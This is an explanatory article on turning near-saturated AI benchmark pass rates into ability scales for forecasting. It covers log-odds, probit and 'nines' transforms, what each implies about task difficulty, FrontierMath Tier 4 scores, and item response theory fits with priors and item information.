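# Turning Saturating AI Pass Rates into Ability Scales for Extrapolation

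## Why pass rates stop showing progress near 100 percent

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers measure what a model can do by giving it a fixed set of tasks, called a suite, and counting how many it gets right. A suite that its makers have published is a benchmark, even if they keep the individual questions private. Each task or question is an item, and the share of items a model gets right is its pass rate. Where testers run each item several times, the pass rate can also be the share of attempts that succeed. FrontierMath Tier 4, a suite of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a simple example. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits one answer to each problem. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. A score of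 40 out of 41 is a pass rate of 97.6 percent.

Developers rerun some suites on each new generation of models to test for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. If the items stay the same, a change in the pass rate must come from the model or from the way the testers ran it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, compares the new model's cybersecurity results with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, the pass rate rose from 78.5 to 100 percent.

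These repeated tests rest on the idea of a threshold, a level of capability at which a developer or government has said that extra safeguards or other action are due. OpenAI says that Astra meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Safeguards take time to build, so it is much better to learn a year ahead that a model will reach a threshold than to find out on the day. A forecaster with pass rates for several generations of models will want to extend the trend to estimate when a model will reach the threshold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that such trends are also worth following over years because a sudden steepening could be an early sign that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research.

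### Running out of room

A pass rate cannot rise above 100 percent, so a very good model and an extremely good one both get that score, as Ho and colleagues point out. A bad model and a terrible one both score zero. Scores distinguish models only between these limits, and models now move through that range quickly.

A benchmark is saturated when pass rates are so close to their maximum that testers can hardly tell the better models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require the top models' scores to be both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models all score around 30 percent, the benchmark is only stagnant, because a better model may still score well above them. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey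 of failures in model evaluation, puts the rate at 54.5 percent among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 percent among those less than two years old.

The count of 29, or nearly half, is a rough figure. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced each benchmark's real size with its square root, so that 10,000 items count as 100. This makes differences between models harder to detect. When they used the real sizes, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Saturation is easier to judge for individual benchmarks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took remarkably long to saturate, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026). On its Diamond subset, all six models in OpenAI's September comparison score between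 92.6 and 96.0 percent.

*SimGuide* (2026) compares ways of telling an AI agent about its user's preferences, and its results suggest what researchers lose when scores approach the maximum. When the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, all five comparisons showed statistically detectable differences. Three did with GPT-4o, and only two with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper attributes this decline to the benchmark, because Claude already had a perfect score on most tasks under four of the six conditions. A stronger model may instead be less affected by how it receives the information, but scores this close to the maximum cannot show whether it is.

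Suppose one new model raises the best score on a 100-item suite from 50 to 60 percent, and a later one raises it from 98 to 99. The first solves ten more items and removes a fifth of the remaining failures (50 down to 40). The second solves only one more item but removes half of the remaining failures (two down to one). The percentages don't show which advance is bigger. If the last two items are far harder than all the others, solving one of them may take more improvement than solving the earlier ten. If the previous model missed an easy item by mistake, solving it takes very little. Either way, the curve must flatten, because no model can gain more than two points from 98 percent.

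### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

The usual first step is to change the scale. The odds of success are the number of passes per failure, p/(1−p), where p is the pass rate. At 50 percent the odds are 1, and at 95 percent they are 19. Odds have no upper limit, but they are lopsided because all pass rates below 50 percent fall between 0 and 1. Taking the natural logarithm gives a symmetrical scale, ln(p/(1−p)), called the log-odds or logit. It runs from minus to plus infinity and is zero at 50 percent, with 95 percent at +2.94 and 5 percent at −2.94.

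| Pass rate | Odds | Log-odds | Standard error of the log-odds, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 88% | 7.3 | 1.99 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 1.01 |

The inverse of this conversion is the logistic function, p = 1/(1+e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns a log-odds x into a pass rate. If a family of models starts at 50 percent and gains one unit of log-odds every year, its pass rate rises by about 23 percentage points in the first year, then by 15, 7, 3 and 1 over the next four years. Progress appears to stall on a chart of the raw scores, even though it is steady on the log-odds scale.

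Log-odds may not show the true rate of progress, because they depend on assuming a logistic curve. That curve is one example of a link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between an AI system's ability and an item's difficulty into a chance of success. Ability is the number a statistical model assigns to a system to explain its successes and failures, and an item's difficulty is the ability at which a system passes it half the time. Another common S-shaped link function comes from the bell curve. Its inverse, the probit, turns a pass rate into a number of standard deviations. We cannot tell which curve is right from a list of pass rates on one suite.

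Log-odds and probits are both monotone transforms of the pass rate, which means they keep the order of values but may stretch or squeeze the gaps between them. In percentage points, the step from 98 to 99 is a tenth of the step from 50 to 60. In probits the two steps are nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.25. In log-odds the step from 98 to 99 is 1.7 times as large as the other (0.70 against 0.41), and on a scale that counts halvings of the failure rate it is about three times as large. The choice of transform therefore determines how much the last few percentage points count, and it affects any forecast made by extending a straight line on the new scale. Nothing so far makes any of these an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts of the thing measured.

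### Stretching the scale adds no information

The last column of the table is a reason for caution, because estimates of log-odds become less precise as pass rates near 100 percent. With n independent items, the standard error of a pass rate p (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(p(1−p)/n), which shrinks as p nears 100 percent. But the log-odds scale magnifies each small change in p by a factor of 1/(p(1−p)), which grows faster than the standard error shrinks. Their product is the standard error of the log-odds, 1/√(n·p·(1−p)). With 100 items, it is 0.20 at a pass rate of 50 percent, 0.33 at 90 percent and 0.71 at 98 percent. To estimate the log-odds of the 98 percent model as precisely as that of the 50 percent model, testers would need almost 1,300 items instead of 100.

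Converting pass rates to log-odds stretches gains near 100 percent, but it stretches the noise by about the same factor. On 100 items, going from 98 to 99 percent is a gain of one point, with a standard error of 1.7 points on the difference. In log-odds, the gain is 0.70, with a standard error of 1.23. On both scales the gain is a little under 0.6 standard errors, and the usual threshold for a real difference is about two. The step from 50 to 60 percent is 1.4 standard errors on both scales.

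The log-odds of a 100 percent pass rate are infinite, so Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench can't be placed on the scale. Analysts often add half a success and half a failure to the counts to get a finite number, but that number depends mostly on this adjustment and on how many items the suite contains.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 6 to 98 percent

All of this happened to one very hard suite, FrontierMath Tier 4, within about fourteen months. It began with 50 problems, of which two are public and 48 count towards the score, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Here are some of the best scores since then, with log-odds calculated from the number of problems solved.

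| Date | Model | Solved | Pass rate | Log-odds (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 3 of 48 | 6.3% | −2.7 (0.6) |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 | 13% | −1.9 (0.4) |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 | 31% | −0.8 (0.3) |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 38% | −0.5 (0.3) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 41 | 88% | +2.0 (0.5) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 | 97.6% | +3.7 (1.0) |

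The first figure is from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, which noted that most leading models scored zero at the time. The low end of the scale is noisy too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro took the record by a single problem, which was not a statistically significant lead. Two runs of the model each solved six problems, but together they solved eight different ones. The next two records come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

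On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the suite, which corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven as part of a wider clean-up of errors. The rise from 38 to 88 percent therefore reflects changes to the suite as well as better models. On the corrected set alone, GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 88, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI then reported 97.6 percent for Astra. Within days Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

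A straight line through the raw scores for January and June reaches about 122 percent in September. More cautious forecasts did no better. In Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money prediction market, traders in May 2026 gave only a 4 percent chance to a best score of 90 percent or more by the end of the year. (This is weak evidence about forecasters in general, and the traders were looking at the uncorrected set.) Log-odds have no upper limit, so a line through them can keep rising without predicting a score above 100 percent, but the last row of the table is an unreliable point to fit it to. With one more miss, Astra's log-odds would have been 3.0 instead of 3.7, and with no misses they would have been infinite.

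### What a score leaves out

A pass rate depends on both the model and the suite, so Astra's 97.6 percent does not mean that it can solve nearly any problem in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra scored 3 percent and the others scored zero. But Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, reported in October that Astra scored 98 percent on TheoPhysEval, a suite of 50 unpublished research-level physics problems, in the same paper that introduced the suite.

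Even in log-odds, the gap between two models depends on the test suite. OpenAI ran the same two models on several cybersecurity suites. In log-odds, Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is 0.4 on SEC-Bench Pro, 0.5 on ExploitGym and 1.8 on SRE-Bench. It is 2.4 (39.0 percent against 5.5) on a newer version of ExploitBench, which OpenAI built from vulnerabilities only a few months old, and infinite on the original ExploitBench. These numbers would agree if log-odds measured only the distance between the two models. Some of the disagreement surely comes from the different skills involved, and some may come from older vulnerabilities that appeared in the models' training data, a concern OpenAI raises. But even if the suites all tested the same skill and nothing had leaked into training, the lead would still depend on how hard the items are and how widely their difficulty varies. Any conversion from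 pass rates to ability therefore makes assumptions about both, whether or not the forecaster notices.

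## What each transform assumes about the spread of task difficulty

Suppose each item in a suite has a fixed difficulty, and a model passes every item below its ability and fails all the others, with no luck involved. Its pass rate p is then the share of items whose difficulty is below its ability θ (theta). This can be written as p = F(θ), where F is the cumulative distribution function of item difficulty, the curve that gives the share of items below any level of difficulty. A forecaster who knows p can find θ by inverting F, which gives θ = F⁻¹(p).

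Each transform of the pass rate therefore goes with one particular spread of difficulty.

| Item difficulties | Pass rate at ability θ | Transform that recovers ability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | θ | Raw pass rate, p |
| Normal: a bell curve | Φ(θ), the area under the bell curve up to θ | Probit |
| Logistic: a bell with longer tails | 1/(1+e^(−θ)) | Log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)) |
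| Exponential: many easy items, ever fewer harder ones | 1−e^(−θ) | −ln(1−p) |

With base-10 logarithms, the last transform gives the number of nines in the pass rate, so 90 percent becomes 1, 99 percent becomes 2 and 99.9 percent becomes 3. Any transform that keeps scores in order is the inverse of some curve of pass rate against ability, and so implies a particular spread of task difficulty. Leaving the scores in percent implies that the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty.

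The formula also explains why raw scores flatten. A small rise in ability increases the pass rate by the share of items whose difficulty falls within that rise, so the pass rate climbs quickly where many items have similar difficulty and slowly where few do. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) likewise argues that how well a benchmark distinguishes competing systems depends mostly on the items near the current frontier of difficulty. The spread of difficulty in the suite also sets the unit of the ability scale. A probit gain of 0.5 means that ability rose by half a standard deviation of the item difficulties, so the same improvement in a model produces a smaller probit gain on a suite whose items vary more in difficulty.

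### One series on four scales

Suppose five models, released at equal intervals, score 50, 70, 85, 94 and 98 percent. The table shows each score on the four scales, with the gain over the previous model in brackets. The last two rows extend a straight line fitted to all five points.

| Model | Raw score | Probit | Log-odds | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 70% (+20) | 0.52 (+0.52) | 0.85 (+0.85) | 0.52 (+0.22) |
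| 3 | 85% (+15) | 1.04 (+0.51) | 1.73 (+0.89) | 0.82 (+0.30) |
| 4 | 94% (+9) | 1.55 (+0.52) | 2.75 (+1.02) | 1.22 (+0.40) |
| 5 | 98% (+4) | 2.05 (+0.50) | 3.89 (+1.14) | 1.70 (+0.48) |
| Forecast for model 6 | 115% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Releases after model 5 until 99.9% | none | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Progress across the same five scores slows in percentage points, is steady in probits and accelerates on the other two scales. Ability has risen at a constant pace if task difficulties are normally distributed, but the pace has more than doubled if they are exponentially distributed.

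The raw line gives an impossible score for the sixth model. The other three forecasts lie within 0.6 points of one another, too close for a suite of 100 items to distinguish. But they imply quite different numbers of failures (about 5, 9 and 11 in every 1,000 items), and the gap widens for later models. If developers release a model every six months and the level that matters is 99.9 percent, the probit line reaches it in about 12 months, the log-odds line in 19 and the line in nines in 24. The forecasts also depend on the method of extrapolation. A straight line fitted to an accelerating series lags behind its most recent points, so repeating the latest gain instead gives 99.5, 99.4 and 99.3 percent for the sixth model.

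Only the probit series is close to straight. This implies that difficulties are normally distributed if ability rose steadily, but that is what the forecaster was trying to find out. Exponentially distributed difficulties and accelerating ability would give exactly the same scores. To separate the two explanations, a forecaster needs evidence about individual tasks, such as the results for each task or the time people need to complete it.

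A good fit to past scores rarely shows which assumption about difficulty is right. A normal curve and a suitably stretched logistic curve never differ by more than one percentage point. But at the ability where that normal curve reaches 99.9 percent, the logistic curve is at 99.5, with five times as many failures. In their work on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues tried replacing their S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, which corresponds to uniform difficulties. On 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, the S-curve explained 86.4 percent of the variation and the straight line 86.8 percent, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well.

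ByteDance's Seed team had the same problem with much cleaner data. For *EdgeBench* (2026), the team had AI agents work for at least 12 hours on each of 134 long tasks and tracked how the average score rose with working time. Four S-curves, each based on a different distribution, fitted the averages with typical errors of 0.390 to 0.404 points on a 100-point scale. The logistic curve fitted best, but by a tiny margin. A straight line in the logarithm of time had an error of 0.717, so the data did show that the curve was S-shaped. These curves plot scores against time rather than ability, but choosing between link functions is difficult for the same reason.

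Knowing how people write tests doesn't settle the shape of the difficulty distribution either. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling*, designers choose items that span a range of difficulty and have clear answers, rather than sampling at random. It also claims, from research on human performance, that difficulties are roughly log-normal, with a long tail of items that very few experts can answer. If so, the probit would recover the logarithm of ability, and equal gains on the probit scale would multiply ability by the same factor. Time-horizon estimates similarly use log-distributed task lengths. But evidence about people taking tests is weak support for a claim about AI systems, and deliberate selection of items could produce almost any distribution.

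### When success on an item is partly luck

Real models do not pass and fail items so cleanly. GPT-5 Pro, for example, did not solve the same problems in both of its runs on FrontierMath Tier 4. A more realistic account gives each item a link function G, so that a model of ability θ passes an item of difficulty b with probability G(θ−b). The pass rate is then the average of these probabilities over all the items:

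p(θ) = ∫ G(θ−b) f(b) db

Here f(b) is the density of items at difficulty b. The effect is the same as adding a random amount of luck to each item's difficulty on every attempt and then counting the items below θ. Luck smooths out the corners of F and makes it less steep.

If the difficulties and the luck are both normal, their variances add. With standard deviations of 2 for the difficulties and 1 for the luck, the blurred curve is normal with standard deviation √5, or about 2.24. The probit is still the right transform, but each unit represents 12 percent more ability than it would without luck. If the difficulties are uniform, the blurred curve is straight in the middle and rounded at the ends. Ho and colleagues justify their S-curve this way, since they expected scores to rise roughly in line with ability unless a benchmark was much too easy or too hard, with smooth transitions in between.

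At the other extreme, all items are equally difficult, and the pass-rate curve is the link function. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes benchmarks that come close to this, with items nearly identical in both difficulty and discrimination (how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes an item's difficulty). For these benchmarks, the right transform depends almost entirely on how luck affects each attempt.

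The combined spread determines how much ability a unit of log-odds represents. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single ability scale for models tested on different benchmarks, allows for this by giving each benchmark its own slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. Going from 20 to 80 percent is a gain of 2.77 in log-odds on either benchmark, but it takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

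Random errors make the last few points especially hard to interpret. A model that scores 98 percent on 100 items may be unable to solve two of them, or it may be able to solve them all but make random errors 2 percent of the time. To score higher, it needs more ability in the first case and more reliability in the second. Testers can distinguish these cases by running the suite several times and checking whether the same items fail.

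The formula also assumes that the gaps in difficulty between items stay the same from one generation of models to the next. *CurveShift* (2026) tests this by comparing models from before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It uses difficulty estimates that do not come from the models' own results. Most of the trend was a general rise in level, but hard items showed an additional gain of about 0.40 log-odds. When hard items become relatively easier in this way, no single F is right for both generations. The paper also warns that if newer models run inside newer supporting software, separating the effects of the two requires extra assumptions.

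### Suites with an easy block and a hard block

All four distributions in the first table are smooth. A suite may instead have many easy items, many very hard ones, and few in between. Suppose 60 percent of the items have difficulty 0 and 40 percent have difficulty 8, with a logistic link function for each item. The first model has an ability of 0, and each new model's ability is 2 units higher than the last.

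| Model | Ability | Pass rate | Probit | Log-odds | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% | −0.52 | −0.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 53% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 6 | 65% | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 8 | 80% | 0.84 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 10 | 95% | 1.67 | 2.99 | 1.32 |
| 7 | 12 | 99.3% | 2.45 | 4.93 | 2.14 |

Ability rises steadily, but on every scale the scores barely move at first and then rise sharply. A forecaster who extends the average gain across models 2 to 4 would predict that model 7 scores 82 percent using the raw scale, 80 using probits, 79 using log-odds and 77 using nines, but it actually scores 99.3. The choice of transform makes little difference here because none of the four accounts for the gap in task difficulty in the middle of the suite.

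Scoring the two blocks separately would have given testers some warning. Between models 3 and 4, the pass rate on the hard block rises from 2 to 12 percent, while the overall pass rate rises by only five points. But testers would notice the rise on the hard block only if it had enough items. With ten hard items, the expected number of passes would go from 0.2 to 1.2.

Combining blocks raises another problem, because taking the log-odds of the average pass rate gives a different result from averaging the blocks' log-odds. If a model passes 99 percent of the items in one half of a suite and 50 percent in the other, its overall pass rate is 74.5 percent, with log-odds of 1.07. The log-odds of the halves are 4.60 and 0, which average 2.30. If the model then gains one unit of log-odds on every item, the average of the log-odds rises by one, but the log-odds of the overall pass rate rise by only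 0.77.

Averaging after the conversion therefore tracks this kind of uniform progress better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report that OpenAI converted the pass rates before averaging them when it forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by extrapolating the mean of the logarithms of the pass rates. But this order requires many attempts at each item. With only a few, many items have a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1, which has no finite log-odds.

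### Perfect scores and lucky guesses

Analysts often handle perfect scores by clipping, which replaces any score beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. Epoch AI clips scores to between 0.001 and 0.999, or log-odds of −6.9 to +6.9. Suppose a sixth model in the first invented series scores 100 percent. With a limit of 0.999, its gain in log-odds is 3.0, more than two and a half times the previous gain. With a limit of 0.99 the gain would be 0.7, and with 0.9999 it would be 5.3. The analyst's choice of limit therefore determines whether progress appears to speed up or slow down, and it can change the extrapolation substantially because the sixth model's score strongly affects the trend line.

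The limit matters less when analysts fit many scores together. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability from all its benchmark scores and includes only models with at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Ho and colleagues avoid infinite values by fitting the S-curve directly to the raw scores. In their fit, a perfect score places the model somewhere near the top of the curve but gives little information about how far along it is.

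Multiple-choice pass rates need correcting at the bottom of the scale because a model that guesses at random still gets about 25 percent of four-option items right. If a model can solve a share k of the items and guesses on the rest with probability g of being right, its pass rate is p = k + (1−k)g, so k = (p−g)/(1−g). Krajewski and colleagues apply this correction before fitting their trends. They estimate g from the average score of ten very small models rather than from the number of options.

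With g at 25 percent, raw scores of 30 and 40 percent become 6.7 and 20 percent. The gap between them grows from 0.44 to 1.25 in log-odds, so a trend that starts near chance looks much steeper after the correction. High scores change little, with 98 percent becoming 97.3, though faulty items call for a similar adjustment near the top. A score below chance becomes negative, so its log-odds are undefined. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance as too noisy. The formula also assumes all guessing is blind. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the correction counts some of those successes as full knowledge.

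### What repeated attempts reveal

Repeated sampling gives the clearest demonstration that the spread of item difficulties determines the shape of an aggregate curve. In these experiments, a model makes k attempts at each problem and passes if any of them succeeds. If the model solves a problem with probability q on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1−q)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But earlier experiments had found that across a suite of mathematics problems, the negative logarithm of the average pass rate shrinks much more slowly, as a power law a·k^(−b). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain this difference.

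Two invented suites show how both can be true. In the first, q is 0.5 for every problem, and in the second, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one attempt per problem, the pass rate is 50 percent on both. With ten attempts, the model fails only 0.1 percent of problems in the first suite but 9 percent in the second, and with 100 attempts, it fails almost none in the first but about 1 percent in the second. The few problems with a tiny q slow the fall in the average failure rate, even though the failure rate on each of them falls exponentially.

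Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near q = 0 is proportional to q^(b−1). Under mild conditions, a power law also requires this density. They then tested the explanation on 128 mathematics problems attempted by Pythia, a family of small open models. Each problem followed its own exponential curve, and the distribution of q had the long tail that the theory requires. If no problem has a q below some minimum, there is no such tail, and the aggregate failure rate falls faster than any power law.

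This is the same formula as for the blurred F, with the logarithm of the number of attempts in place of ability. If we define a problem's difficulty as −ln(q), a power-law tail in q becomes an exponential tail in difficulty, so nines are the right transform. In the suite where q varies evenly, the number of nines grows almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, from 1.04 after ten attempts to 2.00 after 100.

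On artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues first estimated the distribution of q and then calculated the aggregate curve from it. Their error in the exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line directly to the aggregate. This is good evidence for examining individual items before extrapolating, although giving one model more attempts is not the same as building a better model, for which different items may be difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that such neat curves appear because designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty and because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns.

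### Fitting scores to training compute

Earlier forecasters often used training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, in place of ability. Ho and colleagues cite Owen (2024) for the finding that benchmark scores follow a rough S-curve as compute increases, and they took the idea of testing a cut-off straight line from him. They also credit him with showing that forecasts are especially hard before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve. This follows from p = F(θ), because when a model can solve only a few items, its score contains little information about how difficult the rest are. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models to show that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-curves, which could be predicted from smaller models.

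Krajewski and colleagues later found that −log(p) falls as a power of compute. If the logarithm of compute stands in for ability, this corresponds to a Gumbel distribution of difficulty, which has a long tail of hard items. They predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, with an average error of two percentage points over twelve benchmarks. The error was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. They caution that the trend depends heavily on which items a benchmark contains. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts when the models in the fit have at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, and unreliable ones when they have less. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists several documented failures of forecasts that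 estimate training loss (a measure of prediction error) from compute, then benchmark scores from that loss.

Compute is also an unstable substitute for ability, because training methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-curves to the scores that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at each level of compute, then tested the curves on later models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models scoring below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On hard mathematics problems, more than the intended 2 percent of later models scored above it. The researchers tested only levels of compute that both the earlier and the later models covered, so the results on the four benchmarks show that the curves were stable over time, but not that they can predict the scores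 of much larger models.

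## Estimating model ability and item difficulty together

Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each item instead of assuming how difficulties are spread. The data form a table with one row per AI model and one column per item, where each cell is 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The analyst looks for the model abilities and item difficulties that best fit the table.

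### From one parameter per item to four

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(pass) = σ(θ − b)

Here σ is the logistic function, so the log-odds of a pass are θ − b. An AI model has a 73 percent chance of passing an item one unit below its ability and an 88 percent chance of passing an item two units below.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item, so that P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)). For a model one unit above an item's difficulty, the chance of a pass is 62 percent if a is 0.5 and 88 percent if a is 2. A third parameter, c, sets a floor for lucky guesses, and a fourth, d, sets a ceiling for items that even a perfect model sometimes fails. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use all four:

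P(pass) = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

The Rasch model is the Elo rating system from chess in different units. Each attempt at an item is like a game between the AI model and the item. Ho and colleagues make the same comparison, noting that chess puzzles have Elo ratings, as players do. Under Elo, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1+10^(−D/400)). This equals σ(D·ln(10)/400), so one Rasch unit is 400/ln(10), or about 174 Elo points. Elo ratings change after each game, in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected scores, whereas an IRT fit uses all the results at once.

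### How the joint fit works

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the abilities and difficulties that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, alternate between updating the abilities with the item parameters held fixed and updating the item parameters with the abilities held fixed, until the estimates stop changing. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, first estimate the difficulties by averaging over a bell curve of possible abilities, then estimate each AI model's ability.

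In the Rasch model, the best estimate of an ability is the value at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. Suppose a model passes two of three items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1. At an ability of θ = 0.80, its chances of passing the three items are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2, so its estimated ability is 0.80. If the difficulties were 1, 2 and 3, the same two passes would give an estimate of 2.80.

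An AI model's Rasch ability depends on how many items it passes, not which ones, so when every model takes the same items, Rasch abilities rank the models exactly as their pass rates do. Ability is then a monotone transform of the pass rate, with a shape estimated from the data. In the earlier example, the suite had an easy block at difficulty 0 and a hard block at difficulty 8. Once an analyst has estimated those difficulties, pass rates of 60 and 65 percent translate into abilities of 4 and 6, which show the steady progress that the four fixed transforms missed. In the two-parameter model, each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so two AI models with the same pass rate can have different abilities.

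The results determine only the gaps between abilities and difficulties. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every θ − b unchanged, and so every predicted pass rate too. In the two-parameter model, an analyst can also double all the abilities and difficulties and halve all the discriminations without changing any prediction. The scale therefore needs two fixed values, much as the Celsius scale is pinned to the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Takayama and Shimizu set the average ability of a reference group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. (The Rasch model already fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1.)

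A gain of half a unit per year can't be interpreted until these values are known. If an analyst adds newer, stronger models and resets the average to zero, every old model's ability estimate falls even though its results are the same. Fixing two values also doesn't produce an interval scale, because the spacing between them still depends on the logistic curve.

### Perfect scores and unsolved items

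A perfect score has no finite ability estimate, just as it has no finite log-odds, because every increase in θ makes the results more probable. Analysts solve this problem with a prior, a distribution of abilities they consider plausible before seeing the results. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on medical questions, uses a prior partly because it gives finite estimates even for extreme results.

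The estimate is finite, but it depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a model passes 100 items, all of difficulty 0, and the prior is a normal distribution centred on 0. The most probable ability is 3.4 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, 4.5 if it is 2, and 5.2 if it is 3. The prior also lowers ability estimates much more for high scores than for middling ones. With a standard deviation of 1, it lowers the estimate from 0.99 to 0.95 for a model that passes 73 items, and from 4.60 to 3.14 for one that passes 99. A prior centred on the average of past models can therefore make progress at the frontier look slower than it is.

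An item that no model has passed likewise has no finite difficulty. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) left out the Cybench hacking challenges that no model had solved. Truong and colleagues dropped questions on which every model got the same result. Excluding such items is reasonable when fitting past results, but it removes the ones that would be most useful for measuring stronger models. Even a few passes may not be enough to estimate difficulty accurately. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had scored well.

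### Item information

An item's information measures how much a result on it narrows down a model's ability. In the Rasch model it is p(1−p), where p is the model's chance of passing. It peaks at 0.25 when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability, and falls toward 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. If the items are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) sets out. When all the items are equally difficult, this equals the standard error of the log-odds given earlier. Here is how the standard error grows as a model's ability rises above the difficulty of 100 such items.

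| Ability minus difficulty | Pass rate | Information per item | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 3.3 |

A suite can also be imprecise in the middle of its difficulty range. In the example with two blocks, the standard error is 0.26 for the model at ability 0, the difficulty of the 60 easy items, and 0.32 for the model at ability 8, the difficulty of the 40 hard items. It rises to 0.75 for the model at ability 4, because every item is far too easy or far too hard for that model.

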